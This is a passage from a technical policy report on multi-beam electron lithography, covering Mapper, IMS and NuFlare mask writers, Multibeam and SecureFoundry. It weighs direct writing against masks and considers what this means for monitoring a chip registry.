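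The beams form a slit 26 mm wide, the same width as a scanner's exposure field. As the wafer moves under the slit, each beam sweeps sideways over a strip 2 µm wide, and the strips join to fill the field. One pass of the wafer can write a full column of fields.

The number of beams depends on the dose. Slot and colleagues calculated that keeping shot noise within the limits for 45 nm features requires about 4,000 electrons per 45 nm square, or 30 µC/cm². They also planned to expose every area twice in case some beams failed. Exposing 15 wafers per hour, excluding loading and alignment, takes a total current of 150 µA. Divided among 13,000 beams, that is 12 nA each, low enough to keep the spot sharp. They expected at least 10 wafers per hour with loading and alignment included.

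In 2007 Mapper tested the idea with 110 beams. The test column had no moving stage, so the engineers pressed a small piece of silicon against its bottom and swept the beams across the silicon. Ninety-nine beams reached the silicon, and 72 of them wrote recognisable 45 nm lines. Another 25 were out of focus because they were near the edge of the array, and the last two had broken optical fibres.

A second test, with 40 nm lines, measured how evenly the beams wrote. Line widths varied by 3.2 nm (three standard deviations) among 65 neighbouring beams, within the usual limit of 10%, or 4 nm. But they varied by 7 nm within the area written by a single beam, which Slot and colleagues attributed mostly to the spot being 45 nm across instead of the intended 31. Their analysis also used a dose of 65 µC/cm², more than double the dose assumed for the throughput target. At that dose, the planned current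 of 150 µA would write fewer than half as many wafers.

### The tools at TSMC and CEA-Leti

The results attracted customers. In 2009 Slot and colleagues, now with five engineers from TSMC, predicted 10 to 20 wafers per hour from one column and 100 to 200 from a cluster, about as fast as the best scanners of the time. Mapper installed an early 110-beam machine in TSMC's Fab 12. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *TSMC and MAPPER reached joint development milestone*, the machine repeatedly printed features that immersion scanners could not. TSMC's head of research, Shang-Yi Chiang, said the company was convinced that multi-beam writing would be one of lithography's future standards.

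Mapper placed a similar tool at CEA-Leti, a French public research institute in Grenoble, in mid-2009. Semiconductor Digest's *MAPPER Lithography tech resolves 22nm lines, spaces, contact holes in CEA-Leti work* reports features half the size of those in the 2007 test. Mapper's chief executive, Bert Jan Kampherbeek, promised a larger machine in 2012 that would start at 1 wafer per hour and later reach 10.

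These results settled the question of resolution, at least for small areas. They showed little about speed, because 110 beams are less than 1% of the planned 13,000. A full machine would also have to keep all its beams uniform over a whole wafer and supply each one with data.

By 2013 Mapper had revised the design to get more current onto the wafer. In *MAPPER progress towards a High Volume Manufacturing EBDW system*, de Boer, Dansberg and colleagues describe 13,260 beams carrying a total of 170 µA, each split into 49 beamlets to limit repulsion between electrons. The pattern data would need constant correction for small beam-position errors and wafer distortions. At 10 wafers per hour, this would mean recalculating 8 terabytes in four seconds, which would require 1,560 programmable chips. Mapper had built and tested the data system for the 1-wafer-per-hour version, but was still assembling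 the machines it had promised for 2012.

### The FLX-1200

Mapper's first product, the FLX-1200, went to CEA-Leti. It used only the central tenth of the planned slit, with 1,326 beams of 49 beamlets each, which is why some descriptions give it about 1,300 beams and others 65,000. *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (Wieland, Pradelles, Landis and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a machine that processes one wafer per hour and can write patterns for the 28 nm generation. It could also align its patterns with layers from an immersion scanner, so a fab could use both machines on one chip.

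Those figures are specifications, whereas Wieland and colleagues report measured line widths. They wrote 60 nm lines in small fields across a 300 mm wafer and took 824 images, each of a pattern written by a different group of beamlets. The widths varied by 8 nm (three standard deviations), mainly because of differences between the groups. This is 13% of the line width, somewhat more than the 10% that Mapper had treated as the usual limit in 2007. The same variation would be a larger percentage of the finest wires on a 28 nm chip, which have a half-pitch of about 45 nm.

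The stated speed is believable. The Prog.World history gives the total current as about 17 µA. At that current and a dose of 100 µC/cm², the half-covered wafer from the worked example takes 35 minutes to write, which leaves 25 minutes of each hour for loading, measuring and aligning. A standard batch of 25 wafers would take about a day per layer.

| | Planned machine (2013) | FLX-1200 |
|---|---|---|
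| Beams | 13,260 | 1,326 |
| Beamlets | About 650,000 | About 65,000 |
| Current on the wafer | 170 µA | About 17 µA |
| Stated throughput | 10 wph | 1 wph |

The same history attributes the low output to an electron source that was unstable at high currents and to trouble with the tiny columns. But its figures suggest that the FLX-1200 was ten times slower than planned simply because it had a tenth as many beamlets. The planned machine's 170 µA, shared among 650,000 beamlets, comes to 0.26 nanoamperes each, and the history gives the same figure for the FLX-1200, so its beamlets apparently carried their full design current. Mapper never finished a full-width machine, so it is unclear whether the source could have supplied enough current for all 650,000.

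### Bankruptcy and the sale to ASML

Mapper ran out of money and went bankrupt on 28 December 2018. The Prog.World history says that its main investor, Arthur del Prado, had died in September 2016. Del Prado had founded ASM, the Dutch equipment maker that set up ASML with Philips. Other backers, including the Russian state technology fund Rusnano, had put in tens of millions of euros, but investment had stopped by the time Mapper assembled its second machine in 2018.

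A month later ASML (2019), the leading maker of the scanners Mapper had hoped to replace, agreed to buy Mapper's intellectual property for an undisclosed sum. It said it would offer jobs to most of the staff. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, noted that ASML used electron beams for a different purpose and mentioned openings for Mapper's people in the EUV programmes. ASML announced no plan to continue the FLX line.

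Mapper's failure was at least partly financial, and a government that wanted unregistered chips would not depend on investors. Mapper's FLX-1200 would give it a more useful starting point than REBL, because the FLX-1200 was a complete machine that worked on full-size wafers in a research fab. Even so, Mapper had taken 15 years to build a machine that processed one wafer per hour, and the next tenfold gain was still only a design.

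### TSMC's cost case for direct writing

TSMC supported both projects because it expected masks and scanners to become too expensive. Burn Lin set out the argument in *Next-Generation Lithography* (2007), when EUV was still experimental and the alternative was double patterning, which uses two masks for one layer. The table gives his comparison of the methods with a single immersion exposure, with the immersion scanner's price and cost per layer both set to 1. The cost per layer covers exposure, processing and materials, but not masks, which Lin lists separately.

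| Method | Tool price | Wafers per hour | Cost per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, single exposure | 1.00 | 145 | 1.00 |
| Immersion, double patterning | 1.19 | 100 | 2.19 |
| EUV | 1.54 | 100 | 1.67 |
| Direct writing at 20 wph | 0.62 | 20 | 2.67 |
| Direct writing at 40 wph | 0.62 | 40 | 1.42 |

Direct writing is the most expensive method at 20 wafers per hour (wph), but at 40 wph it is cheaper than both double patterning and EUV. The machine price is €20 million in both cases, so the difference comes from speed. Based on a simple fit to Lin's two figures, direct writing becomes cheaper than EUV at about 33 wph. At 1 wph, the speed of the FLX-1200, the same fit gives a cost about 50 times that of an immersion exposure.

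Lin also calculated that a chipmaker could afford to pay €10–16 million for a 20 wph machine and €18–31 million for a 40 wph machine. Floor space was another limit, because fabs are expensive to build. Five 20 wph units would have to fit into the space of one scanner, leaving each about one metre by two.

In his later article for SPIE, Lin put the price of an electron-beam column at several hundred thousand dollars, compared with many tens of millions for a scanner's optics. He added that direct-write tools are faster on coarser layers, so a fab would need fewer columns for those layers. Direct writing also has no 26 by 33 mm limit on chip size, which is attractive to anyone making very large processors.

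The comparison is weak because it used commercial prices for the scanners but took the electron-beam costs from a potential supplier's proposal for machines that did not exist. Suppliers of unfinished machines tend to be optimistic about price and speed, and Mapper's and KLA-Tencor's throughput forecasts were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Lin was still making the case in September 2014, when he presented TSMC's internal estimates for the 7 nm generation at a trade show in Taiwan. Dempsey (2014), in *TSMC*, reports that multi-beam writing was cheaper than EUV with either a 125-watt or a 250-watt source, though no option matched the cost of the previous generation. Lin said that TSMC was trying very hard to make EUV work, but he listed serious problems with it: defects in the masks, the difficulty of protecting them with a film, and layers that might still need two exposures. Direct writing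 would avoid all of these. He said of the direct-write machine, "We have the means on paper to get there."

### Why EUV won

Dempsey notes that EUV received most of the industry's research funding for lithography, while electron-beam writing had been largely TSMC's own project since 2005. ASML could therefore keep working on the EUV light source for years, until it was far more powerful than either version in Lin's 2014 comparison. KLA-Tencor had already left by then, and Mapper, with a much smaller budget, needed a machine thirty times as fast as the FLX-1200 to reach the speed at which direct writing has the advantage in Lin's figures.

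The scanner also had a physical advantage as features shrank, because ASML could use a brighter source while Mapper and KLA-Tencor had to add beams and columns. Meanwhile, the industry moved from 45 nm to 16 nm half-pitch, so the two companies' targets rose faster than their machines improved.

Finally, the customers who could pay to develop a machine that processed 100 wafers per hour had little need to avoid masks. TSMC makes so many copies of each chip that masks add little to the cost of each copy. Buyers who need only a few wafers could not pay for the development. DARPA, the one such buyer with a large research budget, stopped funding it in 2014.

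### The market that EUV left

Those small customers still have no good alternative. de Boer (2023), who helped develop Mapper's machines, wrote *Multi e-beam direct write* after the company failed. He argues that EUV seemed to settle the choice of technology but left two problems open. One was how to make the masks, which multi-beam machines have solved. The other is how to serve chipmakers whose volumes are too small to justify the cost of EUV.

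De Boer compares the two main candidates for direct writing by their claimed throughput, the smoothness of the lines they print, the fineness of the grid on which they place edges, and how far each could scale up. A machine for small production runs would not have to match a scanner's speed. If a mask set costs $10 million and a customer wants 100 wafers, the masks alone add $100,000 to the cost of each wafer, so even slow and expensive direct writing could be worthwhile. Over a run of 100,000 wafers, the same masks would add only $100 per wafer, and direct writing would again have to compete on speed.

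## Multi-beam mask writers and the choice between masks and direct writing

The Viennese company IMS Nanofabrication pursued maskless writing at the same time as KLA-Tencor and Mapper, but succeeded by writing masks instead of wafers. It traces its work on direct writing to a project that ran from 2002 to 2006 and aimed for 1,000 programmable beams. In 2007 it presented its first multi-beam results at a photomask conference in California. The results interested Intel, which invested two years later, and a consortium of Intel, TSMC and the mask makers DNP and Photronics followed. IMS has supplied production machines since 2016.

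A government that wants unregistered chips could also use these machines to write secret masks, then print the wafers on an ordinary scanner. For all but very small production runs, this takes far less writing time than drawing on the wafers directly.

### How a multi-beam mask writer works

A single source produces a broad beam of electrons, and a plate with 512 rows of 512 holes splits it into 262,144 narrow ones. Below each hole, electrodes can push the beam aside so it hits a stop instead of the mask. Lenses shrink the array 200-fold, to a square 82 µm wide in which each beam is 20 nm across. With every beam on, the column delivers the 1 µA used in the worked example.

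Older mask writers use one beam to expose the pattern one simple shape at a time. That became a problem because mask makers distort their patterns to compensate for the way light blurs them, and the best distortions are often curves, which take a very large number of tiny shapes to draw. Klein and Platzgummer report that by 2016 the most complex masks took well over 30 hours to write, while the industry wanted no more than 24. The IMS machine sweeps its beams over the whole mask whatever the pattern, so every design takes the same time. The 2014 version needed up to 15 hours, and the data-path upgrade later brought that below 10.

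A mask's pattern is easier to write because it is four times the size of the pattern printed on the wafer. Platzgummer and colleagues wrote lines with a half-pitch of 24 nm on their prototype. A scanner would shrink those to 6 nm, finer than any current scanner can print. The production machine later wrote 30 nm lines at any angle and individual features down to 20 nm, and IMS Nanofabrication's *Our products* lists its resolution as 14 nm.

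Writing directly on a wafer would not shrink the pattern. Lines with a half-pitch of 24 to 30 nm are finer than a DUV scanner can print in one exposure, but coarser than an EUV scanner can print. A first-generation mask writer therefore could not easily write the finest layers of a leading-edge chip, even if its owner adapted it to hold wafers.

### Current machines and their owners

NuFlare, a Japanese company, entered the market later with a similar design. Peters and Stolberg (2023), in *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development*, report that its MBM-3000 has 500,000 beams, each 12 nm across, and writes a mask in 10 hours. Yasuda, Motosugi and colleagues (2024), in *Recent advancement and future plans on electron multi-beam mask writers*, report a current density of 3.6 amperes per square centimetre, which gives about 2.6 µA with all the beams on. The MBM-3000 has more than twice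 the current of the 2016 IMS tool but takes about as long to write a mask, presumably because finer masks need smaller beams and higher doses.

NuFlare's newest model, the MBM-4000, also has 500,000 beams and places features to within 1.1 nm on masks for the 1.4 nm generation (Washinmura, *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'*, 2026).

Writing times vary with the mask. Peters and Stolberg cite a Samsung engineer who said in 2023 that EUV masks took 14 to 18 hours to write. Semiconductor Digest reports 7 to 12 hours for the MBMW-100 Flex, an IMS model that also writes less advanced masks. Tekscend, an independent mask maker, installed one of these machines in Europe with its partner AMTC.

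IMS had about 50 multi-beam machines in the field by mid-2023, and the number has probably grown since. The eBeam Initiative (2025), an industry forum, surveyed people from 51 companies, and 88% of those who answered expected purchases to rise over the next three years. Some of the machines belong to independent mask makers such as DNP, which has used one since 2017. Trojer and colleagues say the technology is critical for the chipmakers Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC.

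Chipmakers also own much of IMS. Intel (2026) reports that outside investors hold 32% of the company and Intel owns the rest. I-Connect007's *Intel to Sell Minority Stake in IMS Nanofabrication Business to TSMC* (2023) puts TSMC's share at about 10%, bought at a price that valued IMS at $4.3 billion. The investment firm Bain Capital had agreed to buy about 20% a few months earlier.

Intel therefore controls a leading supplier of mask writers, makes its own masks and runs its own fabs. *Intel Expands Photomask Operations* (LaPedus) describes Intel's new 107,000-square-foot mask plant in Santa Clara, which will eventually make leading-edge EUV masks.

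### When a mask is faster than direct writing

A mask takes ten hours to write, but if it is used for 10,000 wafers, that comes to 3.6 seconds per wafer, less than a scanner needs to expose the layer. A direct-write tool has to write the pattern again on every wafer, so its customers can't spread the time this way. That is why IMS could sell a 1 µA machine to mask makers while Mapper's machine, with about 17 µA, was still much too slow for chipmakers.

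The size of the production run therefore decides which method is faster. Suppose a government already has a multi-beam mask writer and wants copies of an AI processor that fills the exposure field. It could write a mask for each layer and expose the wafers with a scanner, or it could adapt the writer to hold wafers and draw each layer directly.

The pattern on a mask is four times as long and four times as wide as the exposure field it prints, so it has 16 times the area. By the write-time formula, if the dose, pattern density and beam current are the same, writing one field directly on the wafer takes a sixteenth as long as writing the mask. Writing 16 fields, about a fifth of a 300 mm wafer, therefore takes as long as writing the mask. The largest processors each fill about one field, so that is 16 chips, including any faulty ones.

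The table shows the writing time for one layer, assuming that a mask takes ten hours and that about 60 whole fields fit on a wafer.

| Production run | Writing a mask | Writing directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 field | 10 hours | 38 minutes |
| 16 fields | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 1 wafer | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 25 wafers | 10 hours | 39 days |
| 1,000 wafers | 10 hours | 4.3 years |

Adding layers doesn't change the break-even point, because it increases the writing time of both methods by the same proportion. A set of 100 masks would occupy the writer for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. In that time, direct writing would finish about a quarter of one wafer. A run of 1,000 wafers would take the same machine more than 400 years. Once the masks were made, scanners running at 220 wafers per hour would need 19 machine-days to expose all 100 layers on those 1,000 wafers.

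### How much the assumptions matter

The dose and the number of masks per layer may differ from the simple case. Allowing for both gives

break-even fields = 16 × (mask dose ÷ wafer dose) × masks per layer

Pattern density has little effect with this type of machine, because the beams sweep the whole area and simply switch off over the gaps. (For the same reason, the 9.8 hours in the worked example is optimistic for a multi-beam mask writer. Over a half-covered pattern, only about half of its 1 µA reaches the resist.)

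The dose could move the break-even point either way. The finest layers may need a higher dose on the wafer than on the mask, and if they need twice as much, the break-even point falls to 8 fields. Coarse layers may need a lower dose. With the 30 µC/cm² that Mapper assumed for 45 nm features and 100 µC/cm² for the mask, the break-even point rises to 53 fields if the data path can keep up, which is still less than one wafer.

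The number of masks matters most to a fab without EUV scanners, because such a fab may need three or four masks for each of its finest layers. An electron beam with enough resolution could write such a layer in one pass. If it replaces four masks, the break-even is 64 fields, or just over one wafer. Few layers combine a low wafer dose with several masks, because the coarse layers that need little charge usually need only one mask.

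The comparison also covers only writing. To make a mask, the government also needs a suitable blank, and must develop, etch, inspect and repair the plate after writing. Inspection is demanding because a flaw in the mask can print on every chip, whereas a direct-writing error spoils only the chip where it occurs. Intel allows no defects in its masks. In the eBeam Initiative's survey, inspection and repair ranked just behind mask writing as investment priorities for leading-edge mask making. Checking masks with EUV light takes specialised equipment, and Fujimura and Willis (2024), in *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry luminaries are confident*, report that the industry expected to check 63% of EUV masks this way by 2026, up from 30% in 2023.

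These steps add time, but not enough to help direct writing much. If they took a full week for each mask and the shop handled only one mask at a time, a mask would take 178 hours instead of 10, and the break-even would rise to 285 fields, which is fewer than five wafers. A real mask shop would average less time per mask, since it can inspect one plate while it writes the next.

To write directly on wafers, the owner of a mask writer would have to pay for a larger stage and wafer-handling equipment, because mask writers hold six-inch plates. The machine would also have to align each layer with the ones below, which isn't necessary for an ordinary mask because it has only one patterned layer.

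This comparison omits access to a scanner, which could reverse the result because a mask is useless without one. A government that already runs an advanced fab has scanners, and a treaty that still allowed ordinary chips would probably let it keep them. A government might prefer direct writing even for hundreds of wafers if it had no scanners, or if inspectors watched every wafer that entered them.

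### Why a registry depends on monitoring mask writers

For anyone with a scanner, using an unregistered mask is a more efficient way to evade the registry than direct writing once production exceeds a few wafers. A registry that lists only the masks a shop declares would miss it. Inspectors would also need to know how each mask writer had been used, for example by matching its operating records with the blanks it used.

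A secret mask set would be easy to overlook. At ten hours per mask, writing 100 masks would take about 11% of one machine's year, or 0.2% of the yearly time available on the 50 machines of 2023. Industry-wide totals would not reveal it, so the record would have to cover each machine and each plate. The masks are also small. A stack of 100 bare plates, each a quarter of an inch thick, would be about two feet high, although clean storage cases would take up more room.

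The limited number of multi-beam writers helps inspectors. For EUV masks, they could concentrate on the customers of IMS and NuFlare. Semiconductor Digest quotes Aki Fujimura of D2S as saying that, in practice, multi-beam writers make all production EUV masks. In a survey by Fujimura and Willis, 95% of respondents thought EUV masks needed these machines. Many respondents work for companies that make or use the machines, but the writing times support their view.

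DUV masks are harder to control because older single-beam machines can still write them. Thirty hours per mask is too slow for a commercial shop, but one machine could write 100 masks at that speed in about four months. A government might well accept that delay for a mask set that could print thousands of wafers. Monitoring only the multi-beam machines would leave this route open, especially for countries that make AI chips without EUV.

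Direct writing becomes more attractive as this monitoring improves. If a government can't use a mask writer without inspectors noticing, it can use a separate direct-write tool instead, which needs no mask writer, blanks or finished plates but has a much lower output.

A government could also write a few test wafers directly while it corrected the design, then make masks only for the final version. It would need fewer secret masks, and they would exist for a shorter time. It would still need a mask writer and a scanner to produce the chips in quantity.

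### Larger masks for High-NA EUV

High-NA EUV scanners, such as ASML's EXE:5200B, accept light from a wider range of angles than ordinary EUV machines. Their optics shrink the pattern fourfold in one direction and eightfold in the other, so a six-inch mask covers an exposure field of only 26 by 16.5 mm, half the normal size.

ASML (2026) says that Intel already uses High-NA for selected layers of some of its processors and has run more than a million wafers through the machines, including tests. Chip designers can fit their layout within High-NA's smaller exposure field or stitch two exposures together. For a large AI processor, stitching takes two masks, and the two halves must line up precisely. According to Peters and Stolberg, Samsung's major concern about High-NA masks was errors at this join.

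The move to 12-inch masks, which ASML and TSMC announced in September 2026, would remove the need for stitching. Samsung has joined their initiative. In an announcement the same day, ASML and Intel described the format as 6 by 12 inches. TSMC plans to use High-NA in volume production from 2030, with six-inch masks at first. The initiative aims to have scanners for the larger masks ready for production by 2033.

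A mask for the full High-NA field would have a pattern of 104 by 264 mm, or 275 cm², twice the present area. At today's speed, a mask that now takes ten hours to write would take twenty. SemiWiki notes, in a discussion of higher doses, that the industry considers a doubling of write time unacceptable, so IMS and NuFlare will probably have to add beams or current. But the total writing time for a large chip would not increase, because one large mask would replace two small ones.

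The mask pattern would be 32 times the area of the field it prints, so the break-even with direct writing for a full-field processor would double to 32 chips, or about half a wafer. Two stitched six-inch masks give the same result. Masks would still be faster for any substantial run.

The larger format could make monitoring easier, because mask shops will need writers that can hold the new plates, and inspectors could register each new writer on delivery. But existing writers will remain important well after 2033, because most layers don't need High-NA and fabs can still print those layers from six-inch masks.

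The new machines could also be somewhat easier to adapt for direct writing, because their stages will have to carry a plate 12 inches long, about the diameter of a 300 mm wafer. Adapting them would still require twice as much stage travel in the other direction, wafer handling, and a way to align each layer with those below. An inspectorate would therefore have reason to check whether a registered mask writer was still writing only masks.

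## Multibeam Corporation: small volumes and selected layers

Multibeam Corporation, based in Sunnyvale, California, sells direct-write tools to small-volume customers that EUV left without a good alternative. David Lam founded it in 2010, thirty years after he started the equipment maker Lam Research. Multibeam has a machine in an American fab, an order from a Taiwanese university and the prospect of $140 million from the US government. No other company seems as close to establishing direct writing as a production method.

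Multibeam's tools are far too slow to write every layer of an AI processor in quantity, but a fab could use one to write a few layers and print the rest from registered masks.

### One beam per column

Multibeam gives each beam its own column, whereas Mapper and IMS split the electrons from one source into many beams that share a column. LaPedus reports that Multibeam's newest machine, the MBX, came out in July 2026 and has about 18 columns. The columns write on different parts of the wafer at the same time, and the electrons in one beam don't disturb those in another. But each beam needs a whole column's space above the wafer, so the tool has few beams and a low total current.

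In *Multiple Columns for High Throughput Complementary E-Beam Lithography (CEBL)* (2012), Multibeam engineers Liu, Tran and colleagues propose placing 88 columns about 3 cm apart above a 300 mm wafer. Each column has its own electron source and focuses the beam with electric fields, which keeps the column compact. The wafer moves back and forth by about 40 mm, and each column writes the area beneath it in stripes 0.1 mm wide.

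Within a stripe, the column steers its beam straight to each feature and skips the empty resist, a method called vector scanning. It also corrects for the stage's movement, so it can write while the stage moves. A conventional tool writes one small field, moves the wafer and waits for the stage to settle before writing the next. According to a paper by Multibeam and the packaging company Deca, which LaPedus quotes, writing without these stops makes the tool about five times faster.

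The MBX accelerates electrons through 5,000 volts (5 keV), a tenth of the voltage in the IMS mask writer. Slower electrons leave more energy in the resist, so it needs a lower dose, but they are harder to focus. Liu and colleagues expected their columns to resolve about 30 nm at 5 keV and 10 nm at 50 keV.

### Claims and measurements

The MBX can write isolated lines as narrow as 30 nm, but Multibeam's *Our Products* gives a limit of 50 nm for dense patterns. A DUV scanner can print features of about 38 nm in one exposure, so on a layer of closely packed wires the MBX is coarser than the scanner it would replace. Its overlay error is typically below 30% of the line width, or 15 nm for a 50 nm line. Burn Lin's overlay figure for the 7 nm generation was 1.5 nm.

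Multibeam isn't trying to compete there. Its president, Ken MacWilliams, told LaPedus that the company's markets "do not need EUV". Those markets include chip packaging, quantum computing and photonics, which uses light to carry signals.

The company's productivity claims vary widely. LaPedus reports a tenfold gain over single-beam tools. Lam and MacWilliams (2024), in *Semiconductor scaling with high-productivity multicolumn electron-beam lithography*, claim a hundredfold gain, and the product page gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times. Eighteen columns that each write five times faster would give a factor of 90, which may be where the hundredfold figure comes from. None of these sources identifies the single-beam tool used for comparison, so the figures can't be converted into wafers per hour.

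The product page gives a speed of 1 to 2 wafers per hour (wph) for each writing chamber, and a machine can have up to three chambers. It doesn't include how much of the wafer the pattern covers, but the 2012 paper can be used to estimate that. For 45 nm features covering 3% of the wafer, written at 5 keV, Liu and colleagues calculated 7.65 wph with 88 columns. With 18 columns, the same calculation gives 1.9 wph, which is within the range Multibeam now quotes.

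The quoted speed therefore probably applies to sparse patterns. If it does, the half-covered wafer from the worked example would take more than seven hours, even with a resist that needs only 20 µC/cm². The columns may have improved since 2012, but each would need about seven times its old current to write that wafer in an hour.

Lam made a more ambitious forecast in *Security Lithography*, an older, undated Multibeam article. He says a system with six writing modules could process 60 wafers per hour, or 10 per module. He doesn't give the pattern density either.

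Published measurements support the resolution but do not cover speed. In *Use of E-Beam Lithography to Optimize Lithography Patterning on SiC Wafers* (2025), Chen, Feng and colleagues tested a Multibeam tool on a warped 150 mm wafer whose surface height varied by 45 µm. The tool mapped the surface and refocused each beam as it went. Lines intended to be 200 nm wide measured between 195 and 201 nm. The paper also shows images of 30 nm lines and 36 nm holes, but gives no writing time for any of these patterns. Five of the eight authors work for Multibeam.

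### Customers and funding

SkyWater, a chipmaker that the US government accredits as a trusted supplier, announced in July 2024 that it had received Multibeam's first production tool. The machine writes on 200 mm wafers at SkyWater's Minnesota fab. SkyWater gives its resolution as below 50 nm, whereas LaPedus gives 80 nm for the same generation of tool. The two figures may refer to isolated and dense features, respectively. SkyWater planned to use the machine for prototypes, chip IDs and sensor circuits too large for a scanner's exposure field.

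National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan placed the first MBX order. Burn Lin, who once made TSMC's case for direct writing, is now a professor there. Multibeam plans to ship the machine in 2027, and the university will use it mainly to develop the wiring that joins several chips in one package, partly in joint projects with Taiwanese chipmakers. Multibeam has also found partners to support customers in Taiwan and Japan, so its tools may spread beyond the United States.

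Multibeam raised $31 million from investors led by Onto Innovation, an inspection equipment maker, and the venture arm of Lam Research (Multibeam, 2025). In July 2026 the US Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to give the company up to $140 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. The department must still complete its checks before making a final award, and would take a minority stake in return. The full amount would exceed the roughly $100 million that DARPA reportedly spent on REBL.

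The government money is for packaging. An AI processor usually sits beside its high-bandwidth memory on an interposer, a piece of silicon or other material that carries the wiring between them. Lam and MacWilliams want to write that wiring directly, with lines 400 nm wide, compared with 2 µm for Deca's laser method. They also want to make interposers as large as a whole wafer, whereas the largest in 2024 covered three or four exposure fields. Multibeam (2026) says denser wiring would cut the power used to move data between chips more than tenfold, an estimate based at least partly on computer models.

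AI is therefore one of Multibeam's main markets, but the company wants to connect AI chips rather than make them. Lines of 200 to 400 nm are well within what its tools have demonstrated.

### SecureFoundry's 65,000 beams

Unlike Multibeam, SecureFoundry (2025), the Texas company that offers to pattern wafers without masks, uses very many beams. Its Hyper-Beam Array probably descends from Mapper's FLX-1200. Silicon Semiconductor reports in *SecureFoundry aims to redefine chipmaking with Hyper-Beam Array (HBA) Lithography System* that the design originated in Europe. Both machines have about 65,000 beams, and the new one covers the wafer twice to make up for missed spots, as Mapper planned. *Rapid Nanofabrication with Maskless Multi-Electron Beam Direct Write System*, a summary by Emanuel, Choi and colleagues from SecureFoundry and the University of Connecticut, cites only one earlier work,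 which is about Mapper.

| | Multibeam MBX | SecureFoundry Hyper-Beam Array |
|---|---|---|
| Beams | About 18 | 65,000 |
| Stated resolution | 50 nm dense, 30 nm isolated | Suited to the 22 to 65 nm generations |
| Stated speed | 1–2 wph per chamber | A 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes |
| Where it operates | At customers' sites, including one planned in Taiwan | Only in secure US facilities |

A 300 mm wafer has nine times the area of a 100 mm one, so at the same pace SecureFoundry's tool would need two and a quarter hours for the larger wafer, or about 0.4 wafers per hour. This figure can't be compared directly with the MBX's higher one if the two companies used different patterns. Mapper's machine had a total current of about 17 µA, while 18 columns with the currents in Multibeam's 2012 paper would supply less than 0.5 µA. If SecureFoundry's beams match Mapper's, its tool should be at least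 thirty times as fast as the MBX on a dense layer.

The 15-minute figure is believable. At 17 µA and a dose of 100 µC/cm², writing half of a 100 mm wafer takes about four minutes, which leaves plenty of time for alignment. SecureFoundry doesn't give the dose or the pattern, so its tool can't yet be ranked reliably against Multibeam's.

SecureFoundry also offers to print some layers of a chip from masks and write the others with electrons, which it presents as a way to fit each customer's budget. For a registry, this mixture deserves more attention than a chip written entirely by electrons, because the fast scanner does most of the patterning.

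### Complementary lithography

In 2010, Yan Borodovsky of Intel proposed complementary lithography, in which a scanner prints parallel lines and a second tool cuts them.

In the process Liu and colleagues describe, the designer restricts each fine wiring layer to straight lines in one direction. An immersion scanner prints lines and spaces 40 nm wide, close to its limit. The fab then coats the sides of those lines with a thin film and removes the original material, which leaves a uniform grid of twice as many lines, each 20 nm wide, at half the spacing. To turn the grid into a circuit, the fab has to cut the lines in many places, often too close together for the immersion scanner to print from one mask. The cuts require four DUV masks, one EUV mask or an electron beam.

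In one section of a real chip design, the cuts cover about 3% of the area. For an 88-column machine at that density, Multibeam's engineers calculated the following speeds, which account for the time to load and align each wafer.

| Size of cut | Dose (µC/cm²) | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 20 | 7.7 |
| 32 nm | 40 | 4.9 |
| 28 nm | 60 | 3.9 |
| 20 nm | 80 | 3.1 |
| 16 nm | 100 | 2.5 |

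The paper's headline figure of about 5 wph applies to 32 nm cuts. At 16 nm it falls to half that. Tennant's law would predict a 32-fold drop, but Liu and colleagues assume that each column can focus the same current, or slightly more, into a smaller spot by raising the voltage. They also raise the dose by only two and a half times. These are calculations based on simulated beams, so they show what the design might achieve rather than what a machine has done. (The paper gives the total current as 2.2 milliamperes, but its own writing times match 2.2 microamperes.)

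Vector scanning also reduces the data rate. Each column needs only five or six bytes to place a cut, which works out to about 400 megabytes per second. Together, 88 columns need 0.28 terabits per second, a small fraction of the rate needed by a tool that must switch its beams on or off at every point on the wafer.

Complementary lithography could badly weaken a mask registry. A grid of identical lines contains almost no information about the circuit, so two very different chips could use the same line masks. The cuts in those lines, and the holes that connect wiring levels, determine what the chip does. If a fab wrote all the cuts and holes with electron beams, an inspector could examine every mask there and learn little about the product.

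That would take much better tools than Multibeam sells today. The MBX has a fifth as many columns as the proposed 88-column machine and can't write 16 or 20 nm cuts. Even the 88-column machine would spend about four hours on a wafer with ten layers of 16 nm cuts, not counting the connecting holes.

### Customising a single layer

A fab needs much less writing time if it customises only one layer, and chipmakers have long built products this way. The Computer History Museum's *1967* describes the gate array, a wafer of unconnected transistors made in advance. The last wiring step connects them into the circuit a customer has ordered, which shortens the wait for a prototype from months to days. In 1967 IBM and Texas Instruments, working for the US Air Force, used a computer to generate a different wiring mask for every wafer.

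Electron beams made the final mask unnecessary. *Security Lithography* credits IBM with developing single-beam direct writing in the 1980s, but other work was under way by 1980, when *IC fabrication using electron-beam technology* described a pilot line that made 256-bit memory chips by direct writing and tested them to military standards. Watakabe, Tsukamoto and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric sent patterns from a computer to an electron-beam machine at one megabit per second (*Fabrication of ECL gate arrays on quick turn-around line*, 1983). *Application and evaluation of direct-write electron beam for ASIC's* (1988) covers custom chips with 24,000 logic gates and reports that low doses caused no visible damage to the transistors.

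The features on the 1980 and 1988 chips were more than a micrometre wide, so a single beam could write them fairly quickly. As features shrank, direct writing remained a specialised option. *Electron beam direct write lithography flexibility for ASIC manufacturing* (Pain, Jurdit and colleagues, 2005) still presented it as a complement to masks for low-volume custom chips.

The company eASIC found a way to write even less. Its founder, Zvi Or-Bach, reasoned that a chip could have fixed wires and only the vias, the small vertical connections between wiring levels, needed to change from one customer to the next. Design & Reuse's *Gate-array-like processes gain ground* recounts that he thought writing the vias directly would be economical because they cover so little of the wafer. In the finished product, according to Design & Reuse's *Structured ASICs*, four levels of metal carried a fixed set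 of tracks, and one layer of vias determined which tracks were connected.

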